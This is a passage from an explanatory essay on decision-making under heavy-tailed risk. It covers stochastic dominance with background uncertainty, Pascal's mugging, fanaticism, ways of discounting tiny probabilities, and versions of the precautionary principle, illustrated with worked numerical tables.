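| −$1 trillion to $1 trillion | $707,000 |

The price is finite even though the safeguard's expected benefit is infinite. It rises slowly as the background widens, because losses much larger than the background's spread add little to it. A background a thousand times wider raises the price only about fourfold or fivefold. Above that price, buying the safeguard is optional. Tarsney finds that background uncertainty similarly sets a finite price that a player must be willing to pay for the St Petersburg game.

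With a normally distributed background, the safeguard does not dominate at any price above zero. Far out on the good side of a normal curve, nearly all the probability of exceeding a given level lies just above it, so a small certain cost reduces the chance of reaching that level more than a 1% chance of a huge loss does. The safeguard can therefore dominate only if the background has a heavy tail of unexpected gains. According to *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020), a heavy tail on the bad side alone does not guarantee that the gamble with the higher mean dominates.

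### Gambles that stay optional

A second theorem of Tarsney's shows why background uncertainty does not make every gamble with a high expected value compulsory. A gamble is compulsory only if, given that uncertainty, it raises the chance of reaching some payoff by more than the alternative raises the chance of reaching any payoff. If the choice is between a certain benefit s and a probability p of an enormous one, p must be greater than roughly s divided by the background's interquartile range, the width of its middle half. Suppose the choice is between saving 10 lives for certain and a tiny chance of saving vastly more, and the interquartile range is equivalent to a billion lives. The gamble is then not compulsory if its chance of success is below about 1 in 100 million, however many lives it could save.

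Tarsney shows the difference with an action that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving some lives. The background is a Laplace distribution with 95% of its probability within 500 lives of zero.

| Lives that might be saved | p at which the action has a positive expected value | p at which the action dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

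With modest stakes, dominance and expected value require nearly the same probability. With the larger prize, dominance requires a probability 12 times as high as expected value does. Replacing the background with a Cauchy distribution that has the same 95% range raises the probability dominance requires for the larger prize to 0.95%, so a heavier tail does not always make dominance easier to achieve.

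This lets people refuse some tiny chances of enormous benefits without having to ignore small probabilities altogether. The probability below which they may refuse depends on what they would give up and how much background uncertainty they face. Whether they should be free to refuse is part of the wider dispute over fanaticism.

### Should unrelated uncertainty affect a choice?

Tarsney uses the example of Methuselah's box to answer the objection that it seems strange for a decision about a safeguard to depend on how many happy beings live in galaxies that nobody will ever reach. The box has nothing to do with Methuselah's choice, but once it exists, he can no longer say that the safe option guarantees him 100 good years. Distant galaxies put a utilitarian who cares about the total welfare in the universe in the same position.

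The reply works well for people who care about the total. Methuselah does, because he will live through the sum of the two amounts. Someone who wants to make a difference, and doesn't mind how much good exists elsewhere, can reject the comparison, because they would count only the effect of the safeguard and leave out the background.

Even people who care about the total need a wide background. Tarsney argues that they have one, since nobody knows how large the universe is or how much welfare it contains. He cites a prior that astronomers use, under which the probability density of the universe's volume V falls as V^(−5/3), a tail index of 2/3. Measurements cannot distinguish one very large finite universe from another, so they barely change this tail. He puts the interquartile range of the universe's total value at the equivalent of at least a billion lives. The evidence for a wide background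 is strong, but the exact shape of its tails comes mostly from the prior.

The background must also be independent of the choice, a condition that is harder to meet for catastrophes than for everyday risks. A harm that could end civilisation would change most of what will happen on Earth, so later events here cannot count as independent background. Only the past and distant parts of the universe remain, and these seem least relevant.

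A government might consider only effects on its own citizens. Tarsney thinks that people with such narrow concerns still face enough background uncertainty for most ordinary choices, because their other gains and losses are large compared with the stakes. This argument is less convincing for a heavy-tailed harm, which could exceed everything else the government cares about. A narrower background also lowers the highest price that dominance can justify, as the safeguard example shows.

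If the universe is infinite, its total value may be infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Tarsney admits that this complicates his argument. But if two options give each infinite outcome the same probability, we can still use dominance, but not expected value, to compare them by their finite outcomes.

Other critics question dominance when expected values are infinite. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne imagine two St Petersburg tickets, linked so that exactly one pays the minimum of $2. A combination of half of each ticket pays $3 with probability 1/2, $5 with probability 1/4, $9 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the original game with $1 added to every prize, so the combination dominates each ticket. They see this as a reason to reject dominance, because an average of two things should not be better than both. Tarsney replies that this rule about averages holds for finite expectations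 but need not hold for infinite ones. His reply is persuasive, since anyone offered the two lists of prizes without being told where they came from would choose the one with the extra dollar.

Dominance might also demand too much. With a wide enough background, it can require people to give up a guaranteed benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of a much larger one. Tarsney accepts this, and says that we would then have a better argument for such gambles than expected value provided. His conclusion follows if the background is that wide and independent, and if the total is what matters. People who find the gamble absurd therefore have a reason to re-examine those assumptions before rejecting dominance.

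## How much should tiny probabilities of enormous harm count?

A ceiling on the size of a harm makes its expected loss finite, but remote possibilities can still determine which option is best. A 1-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of 8 deaths. Someone who minimises expected deaths would let five people die for certain to remove that chance, even though the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it allows any probability above zero to outweigh any certain finite loss, as long as the possible harm is large enough.

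### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as believers, because even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Every way of living then has some chance of an infinite reward, and the infinities arguably cancel out.

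Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people unless you pay. The many-gods reply no longer works, because finite amounts cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If paying lowers the chance of 10^30 deaths by even 1 in 10^20, it saves an expected 10 billion lives.

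In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

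Trusting larger promises less is a natural response, but it works only if trust falls fast enough. If the probability that the mugger delivers x days is proportional to x^(−α), the expected gain is proportional to x^(1−α), so larger promises are worth less when α is above 1 and more when α is below 1. The mean of a Pareto distribution is also infinite when α is below 1. Yudkowsky worried that a standard way of assigning probabilities makes trust fall too slowly. This method halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, but a very short description can specify a gigantic number. In the notation he uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

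In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer without appealing to magic. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it.

### The devil's deals

Fanaticism is hard to avoid even for people who never calculate an expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%. Each later offer again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

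| Deals accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each deal looks better than the one before, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

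- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Recklessness:** for any certain prize and any probability above zero, a large enough prize at that probability is better.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof takes the same steps as the story. If a theory is not timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, so a series of improvements can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last gamble in the series above the certain prize at the start. This ranking is called recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

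The argument also works for harms. Suppose someone would always choose a given harm over one ten times larger at 99.9% of the probability. After 50,000 such comparisons, starting from a certain year of suffering, transitivity commits them to accepting that year to avoid a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. They can escape this conclusion by being timid, but then at some point they must be willing to accept a harm any number of times larger to make it slightly less likely.

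The series of deals ends early if the deaths are limited to people alive today. Nine deals turn one certain death into a 99.1% chance of a billion deaths, and a tenth would require more people than exist. If only present people count and every death is equally bad, no chance below 1 in 8 billion can outweigh one certain death. The full problem arises for harms with no known upper limit, such as the loss of all future generations.

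### Bounded utility

If utility has no lower limit, expected utility theory is reckless about harms, because a tiny probability of a sufficiently bad harm can outweigh any certain harm. At probability p, the uncertain harm only has to be more than 1/p times as bad as the certain one. The usual remedy is a bounded utility function, which Ikefuji and colleagues also recommended in response to the dismal theorem.

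Bounding the badness of harms encourages people to gamble with them. Suppose the badness of x deaths is x/(x + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. A billion deaths then score 0.5 and 8 billion score 0.89. A 50% chance of killing all 8 billion people scores 0.44, so it counts as better than the certain death of a billion, even though the expected death toll is four times as high. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound on value, because each additional year of suffering does not seem less bad than the one before.

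A bound can also make a choice depend heavily on how much good already exists. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) imagines that the world almost certainly contains 10 billion happy people, but has a 1-in-10^18 chance of containing only one. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is large, and the other adds a single life if it is small. If 10 billion lives are already close enough to the upper bound, bounded utility favours the second option. That is harder to accept than fanaticism, because it favours a tiny chance of a tiny benefit. A much higher bound avoids this result but, as Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, can still produce choices that seem fanatical.

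### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error, and people may ignore probabilities smaller than that margin. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that the threshold would need its own margin of error. Repeating the argument would raise the threshold until people could ignore everything.

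Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions to rely on long-run averages. Wilkinson answers that, in ethics, the result depends on the decisions of countless people, so even long shots eventually succeed. This is a good answer for risks that many people run separately. If each of 8 billion people ignored a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 would die. The answer is less convincing for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

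Defenders of a threshold also disagree about where to put it. Barrett cites proposals of 1 in 10,000 from Buffon in 1777, 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet in 1785, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton. For a heavy-tailed loss, this choice can determine the answer. Suppose a loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 0.8, as in the safeguard example. Its expected value is infinite, but ignoring the worst outcomes makes it finite:

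| Share of worst outcomes ignored | Largest loss that still counts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $100 billion | $36 million |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | $2.8 trillion | $74 million |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | $1.3 × 10^25 | $27 billion |

The largest loss in the last row is far more than all the wealth in the world, so Monton's threshold would not exclude any loss that could actually happen. The expected loss would then depend on the ceiling, as it does without a threshold.

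These figures come from ranking the outcomes by size and ignoring the worst of them. A simpler rule ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, but its results depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Losses of $1 million to $2 million could count as one likely outcome, or as a million unlikely ones that differ by a dollar. Beckstead and Thomas describe a rule called tail discounting that avoids this problem. It sets aside a small share of the best and worst outcomes and uses them only to break ties.

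Tail discounting still gives strange results when a good or bad outcome might happen anyway. In an example from Barrett, a charity would certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 1-in-10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is a separate 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever anyone does, that outcome is no longer rare enough to ignore, so the project's tiny addition to the outcome's probability counts and tail discounting favours the project.

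Barrett leans towards ignoring tiny probabilities that one's own choice will make an enormous difference. This approach gives the same answer with or without the separate 1% chance, but it sometimes violates stochastic dominance. It can also leave serious risks in place when many people have to act. Suppose each of a million people can lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100 million. Together they could lower it by one percentage point, but under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, each could ignore their own contribution.

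Any exact threshold also seems arbitrary, so Barrett proposes a vague one, like the boundary of a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but a single grain is clearly not a heap. Similarly, no single one of the devil's deals seems to make the probability negligible, but a chance of 1 in 10^21 clearly is negligible. A vague threshold is a reasonable answer to the devil, but it is less useful to an insurer who needs a figure for the expected loss and would get $36 million from one threshold and $74 million from another.

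Another way to avoid an exact threshold is to rule out possibilities one knows to be false and maximise expected utility over the rest. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls this knowledge-based discounting. Someone who knows that the mugger has no magic powers can keep the wallet. But a forecaster who doesn't know how large a harm will be usually can't claim to know that the next event won't be a thousand times larger than any on record.

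### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. His own intuition favours preventing the death, but he gives that intuition little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

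One of the main arguments for fanaticism, from Beckstead and Thomas, starts from the idea that events we cannot affect should not change our choices. Suppose a large project has a 1% chance of saving a million lives, and a small project has a 1-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000. The two would succeed in different circumstances. The large project is obviously better. Now suppose that in exactly the circumstances where the large project would succeed, 1,000 people in a distant galaxy will survive whatever we do. Counting them, the large project gives a 1% chance of 1,001,000 survivors, and the small one gives a 1.0001% chance of 1,000.

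If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, the large project must still be better. A much larger number of survivors therefore makes up for a slightly lower probability. The same reasoning works for other numbers, so it rules out timidity. Once timidity is ruled out, the devil's deals lead to fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principle behind this argument conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose the prizes of a St Petersburg ticket are lives saved instead of dollars. Tickets A and B each save one life fewer than the original ticket at every step, so the original dominates both. If distant events are irrelevant, two original tickets, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than A here and B there.

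However, we can link the tickets with an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, A saves one life and B saves twice as many as the original ticket, minus one. If it lands tails, A and B swap roles. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always save exactly as many lives as two original tickets. The two pairs are therefore equally good, which contradicts the earlier conclusion. If value has no limit and only the number of lives matters, we have to give up either stochastic dominance or the irrelevance of distant events.

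Wilkinson also relies on the idea that learning more should not predictably reverse a ranking. Russell finds that fanaticism conflicts with this idea too. Suppose one St Petersburg ticket pays $1 more than another at every step. The improved ticket is better, by dominance. But a fanatic values a St Petersburg ticket above any finite sum. Whatever the improved ticket turns out to pay, the fanatic would then prefer the other ticket if its payout were still unknown, so learning the improved ticket's payout predictably reverses the ranking.

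Supporters can revive both arguments by restricting these principles, for example to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Barrett objects that the reason for ignoring distant galaxies does not depend on how many outcomes a gamble has. The objection is fair, but the restricted principle is still attractive, and any view that rejects fanaticism and keeps stochastic dominance has to violate it. Russell finds neither original argument persuasive and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

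### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one, even though together the trades lose them money for no benefit. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that money pumps can exploit people who ignore small probabilities. Barrett gives an example with an unrealistically high threshold of 5% for ignoring a probability. There are two boxes, and a 10% chance that both are winners.

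| | Winners (10%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1 million or nothing, with equal chances | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $10 |

The overall chance of the $1 million is 5%, so these people ignore it. They value the risky box at $20 and the safe box at $109, and pay something to get the safe one. Then they find out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the chance of the $1 million rises to 50%, which is too high for them to ignore. If they are not, the risky box contains $10 more than the safe one. Either way, they pay again to switch to the risky box, which they could have had for free.

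Fanatics face a different money pump. Someone with a St Petersburg ticket will pay a little to exchange it for an improved one. Once they learn what the improved ticket pays, they will give up any finite amount to get the original back. Barrett considers this worse because the loss has no limit, and concludes that money pumps either favour ignoring small probabilities or favour neither side. But the fanatic's money pump needs prizes that nobody could fund, while the one with the boxes needs only ordinary sums and a probability near the threshold. Bounded utility can avoid both problems, which is one of its main attractions.

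### Experiments on losing everything

In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested how people choose when they have a very small chance of losing everything. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two gambles.

For about half of the participants, only the higher-paying gamble could wipe out all their points, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000. They slightly preferred the safe option. For the rest, both gambles could wipe out everything, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the lower-paying gamble and 15 in 10,000 for the other. They strongly preferred the riskier gamble. Yet the experimenters had set the payoffs so that, in both groups, the riskier gamble had the higher expected value below 5,000 points and the less risky one did above, but people chose much the same way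 however many points they had.

In a second experiment with 485 people, the chances of total loss were ten times higher, and the less risky gamble always had the higher expected value. For a single choice, people again preferred the less risky gamble when it was completely safe and the riskier one when both risked total loss. The experimenters also asked people to choose a policy for 2,000 simulated games. Here, people showed no clear preference when both gambles risked total loss, although the less risky one would have earned about 2,600 more points on average.

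People seemed to notice whether a total loss was possible but gave little weight to how likely it was. They could lose at most 70 cents, and were guaranteed a separate payment of $1.25, so the experiments are weak evidence about choices involving death or bankruptcy. The results support Wilkinson's distrust of intuitions about small probabilities. But that distrust also weakens the case for fanaticism, because the devil's deals rely on an intuition that each 0.1% fall in probability is worth accepting, even when the probability is already minute.

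### Which probabilities are in dispute?

A 1% or 0.1% chance is too large to count as tiny in this debate. Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, is 0.01%. Barrett, who defends ignoring tiny probabilities, says 1% is above any plausible threshold, and Wilkinson calls it foolish to ignore a chance that large. The disputed examples involve far smaller chances, such as 1 in 10^16 for Bostrom's mugger and less than 1 in 10^21 for the devil's last deal. Rejecting fanaticism therefore doesn't justify ignoring a 1% chance of catastrophe.

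The dispute can still affect how much to spend on preventing a fairly likely event, because its worst versions may be very unlikely. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and its size has a tail index of 0.5. The overall chance of a loss at least 10,000 times the minimum is 1 in 10,000, so Buffon would ignore losses larger than that. Condorcet would ignore losses above about 2 million times the minimum. Someone who maximises expected value would count all losses up to the ceiling.

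## When does a heavy tail justify precaution?

A regulator who compares expected losses, or who ignores tiny probabilities, needs to know how likely the worst outcomes are. For a harm with no typical size, regulators often have to decide without knowing this. Precautionary principles are rules for doing so. The mildest only warns against waiting for certainty, while the strictest forbids anything that nobody has shown to be safe.

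### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is hard to dispute, since people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. But it doesn't specify how much to spend, and judging what is cost-effective requires the same estimates that a heavy tail makes unstable.

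The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are unproven, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk. For example, if a new drug might cause cancer, approving it may kill patients, but keeping it off the market may let patients die of the disease it treats. Nobody can prove either choice safe, so the strong form seems to forbid both.

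Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that only people who propose something new must prove it is safe. That removes the contradiction, but they then need a reason to be more lenient about the dangers of leaving things as they are. Sunstein thinks the usual reasons are psychological. People mind losses more than missed gains, and they wrongly believe that nature is benign. His objection defeats a rule that covers every risk, but it might not defeat one limited to a few.

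### Ruin under repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the burden of proof on an action's proposers, but only when the possible harm is both systemic and irreversible. Systemic harm spreads through a whole system, such as the world's food supply. Irreversible harm, or ruin, is a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. Where the possible harm meets both conditions, they would forbid the action until its proposers show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

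One argument for precaution is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes n independent risks, each with a probability p of ruin, survives them all with probability (1 − p)^n. If a 1% risk is taken 100 times, the chance of survival is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Risk of ruin each time | Survive 1 | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 | Survive 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
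| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Ruin becomes certain only if risks of it keep coming and do not shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before, the chance of surviving all of them is 98%. Taleb and colleagues therefore go further than the arithmetic supports when they conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

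One argument for precaution is that anyone who accepts a risk as a one-off will find the next one just as acceptable. This is a good reason to judge such risks together and limit their total. But a limit would still permit some of them, such as 100 risks of 1 in a million each.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so the loss is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. But the loss is infinite only if the future would otherwise have been endless. If humanity already faces a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction every year from natural causes, its expected future is about a million years long. An extra 1% risk of extinction shortens that expected future by 10,000 years, and an extra 1-in-a-billion risk shortens it by about nine hours. Taleb and colleagues accept that major mass extinctions have struck in the past, at intervals of millions of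 years, so they too have reason to expect some such limit.

Taleb and colleagues argue that people who distrust climate models should want more precaution, because doubt about a model widens the range of outcomes. Suppose a shock of more than 10 units would cause ruin. If shocks follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ruin is about 8 in 10^24. Doubling the spread raises it to about 3 in 10 million, which is still tiny. If shocks follow a Cauchy distribution with half of all outcomes within 1 unit of zero, the chance is 3.2%, and doubling the spread raises it to 6.3%. The argument holds if the doubt is about the spread. Someone who thinks the models predict too much warming on average could reasonably want less precaution.

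### Harm that stays local and harm that spreads

Many small failures largely average out when they are local and independent. But if the parts of a system depend on each other, one failure can set off others, and the total harm then has a heavy tail. Taleb and colleagues give the financial crash of 2008 as an example.

They apply this distinction to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they consider its reach limited, so they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody can recall them afterwards. Farmers also plant the same few varieties over huge areas. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified.

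This version of the precautionary principle generally pairs local harm with thin tails and systemic harm with heavy ones, but nuclear accidents do not fit that scheme. Chen and Wang published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear losses, which makes the tail about as heavy as the one estimated for epidemics. If nuclear power deserves an exemption, it must be because its worst accidents fall well short of ruin. A heavy tail therefore triggers the principle only if it extends as far as ruin.

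The decision then depends mostly on whether people classify a risk as systemic, and that classification can be difficult. Taleb and colleagues exempt antibiotics as long as their use stays local. But an appendix to their paper lists treatment-resistant bacteria among the harms of antibiotics, and these bacteria can spread from person to person.

Showing that something spreads also doesn't show that it could cause ruin. Potatoes and tomatoes spread from the Americas to the rest of the world without causing an environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that farmers had developed these crops slowly under local conditions, and that a safe record proves little. They are right about the record, because if each trial carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin, there is still a 37% chance that 10,000 trials will all pass safely. But that point applies to every new thing that spreads, so regulators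 can't use it to tell the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. For that they need an account of how the harm could become ruinous.

### Maximin

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases without treating those cases as infinitely bad. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

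Maximin is a rule for deciding without probabilities. It chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. That seems right if we know nothing about the probabilities, but if the chance of the bullet were 1 in 10 million, some people would choose A.

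The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together: probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end unacceptably badly. Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. The principle is persuasive in such cases largely because the chooser gives up little of value by being cautious, but most disputes over regulation concern technologies whose benefits people care about.

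Maximin has another weakness when a harm is heavy-tailed, because it favours only precautions that make the worst outcome less bad, and few real precautions do. Suppose the largest possible loss is $1 trillion, and the safeguard discussed earlier cuts the chance of an event from 2% to 1%. The worst case is a loss of $1 trillion without the safeguard and $1 trillion plus its price with it. Maximin therefore rejects the safeguard at any price, even though it halves the chance of every large loss.

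In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive in some cases, including when probabilities are unavailable and when distributions have fat tails. He describes a fat tail as one that makes very bad outcomes more probable than merely bad ones, but under a power law larger losses are always rarer. When the tail index is below 1, the largest losses still add the most to the expected loss. This is a reason to pay special attention to the worst cases, but it relies on expected value, which maximin ignores.

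### Large but finite losses

If ruin is infinitely bad, the principle of Taleb and colleagues is open to an old objection to Pascal's wager. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) repeats Alan Hájek's example of someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. That person still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value too. Similarly, burning fossil fuels might ruin the planet, but cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. If both disasters are infinitely bad, both policies have an infinite expected loss, and expected loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

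Rendall therefore treats the loss as enormous but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and high emissions are much more likely than emission cuts to end in permanent disaster. We can accept his argument without believing the more alarming forecast. Suppose fire insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 if your house burned down. You give 60% credence to an adviser who puts the yearly chance of fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40% to one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. If you followed only the adviser you trust more, the insurance would be worth $50 and you would refuse it. Weighting both gives 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230, so you should buy it. Of that $230, $200 comes from the adviser you trust less, much as the fattest-tailed candidate dominates Weitzman's average.

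Using this method for a catastrophe requires judging how bad the catastrophe would be. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) agrees that an unlikely disaster may matter more than the most likely outcome, and regrets that climate scientists concentrate on what is likely. But he rejects the idea that the loss is unlimited, because humans are "a finite species living on a finite planet".

Broome also doubts that the deaths alone would make the disaster dominate. The likely amount of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion has an expected toll of 80 million, which is not much higher. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and he considers tens of trillions a conservative estimate of their number. If each of those missing lives counts as a loss, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least 100 billion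 lives, over a thousand times the expected deaths. Yet most people think that adding someone to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Whether the small chance of extinction should dominate climate policy therefore depends on an unsolved moral question that better data on the tail can't settle.

Large finite stakes also bring back the dispute over tiny probabilities. With ten trillion future lives at stake, a 1-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Rendall discusses whether we should stop broadcasting television if the signals are even slightly more likely to attract aliens who destroy the Earth than aliens who save it. He admits that the question seems absurd but won't dismiss it. In practice, he supports the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that well-grounded fears of apocalypse take priority over equally well-grounded hopes, but he would limit it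 to a few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war.

### When the precaution is risky too

Sunstein warns that removing a worst case may impose high costs and risks, create new dangers of unknown probability, or give up large benefits, including unlikely but enormous ones that he calls "miracles". The size of a miracle can be as uncertain as that of a catastrophe.

Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of ending a disease that kills a million people a year, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million. A study would reveal whether the catastrophe would happen. Each year of waiting adds 10,000 expected deaths from the disease, and the study prevents 100,000 expected deaths from the catastrophe, so it is worth waiting up to ten years for the result. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, it is worth waiting up to 100 years. If the technology might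 instead end ten such diseases, the limit falls from ten years to one. If the size of either the harm or the benefit is uncertain by a factor of ten, the limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten too.

People can usually adopt a technology later, but they can't undo a catastrophe. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares precaution to buying an option, in which regulators give up some benefits now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. This is a good argument for delay when regulators expect to learn something useful in the meantime, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. Delay is also irreversible for the people who die waiting for the technology.

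Taleb and colleagues accept that precautions can create new systemic risks. They recommend removing the source of a threat, or adding barriers that stop harm from spreading, instead of adding a new technology to counteract it. This advice is sensible when the threat comes from something people can stop doing, but it doesn't help against an asteroid, because deflecting one requires a new intervention.

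They also reject the argument that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They point out that the corn Americans turn into ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people, and that vitamin supplements are an alternative to rice modified to supply vitamin A. If they are right, society would lose little by banning the crops, and Rawls's condition about gains holds. But then the case for the ban depends partly on that loss being small, although they say that society should avoid ruin "at all costs". Without good alternatives, they would have to weigh the famine against the risk of ruin.

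The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another way to keep precaution from forbidding everything. His principle restricts an activity only if it could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, uses this principle to defend strong climate policy. Steel holds that no plausible mechanism leads from cutting emissions to a comparable catastrophe. The test seems reasonable for climate change, where physics supports one side much better than the other. It reduces the need for exact probabilities, but people still have to judge probability roughly when they decide which mechanisms are plausible.

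### What advisers should report

Officials can't take precautions against a tail that nobody has told them about. Frank argues that scientific advisers have a duty to state their uncertainty honestly and a duty to consider what happens if they are wrong. He uses the philosopher Richard Rudner's example of an inspector, who should demand stronger evidence before approving a drug than before approving a batch of belt buckles, because mistakes about drugs are worse. Advisers also choose the models that produce their probabilities, and officials often can't check those choices. This is a problem for the view, held by some philosophers, that advisers should report only the probabilities and leave the values to officials.

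Whether an analysis includes a heavy tail can make a large difference to its estimate of harm. Frank cites a study in which the economist Simon Dietz ran a climate model called PAGE with a heavy tail and capped losses at 99% of consumption. In a scenario that stabilised greenhouse gases, one set of assumptions gave an average damage of $378 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a 5th percentile of $27 and a 95th percentile of $1,741. For a similar scenario, a United States government working group got an average of about $43 from the same model. Part of the difference is because the working group gave less weight to the future. Even so, an official who saw only the $43 figure would not learn how much damage the tail could add. Daniel Farber warns that leaving out catastrophes because nobody can quantify them can seriously skew an official analysis.

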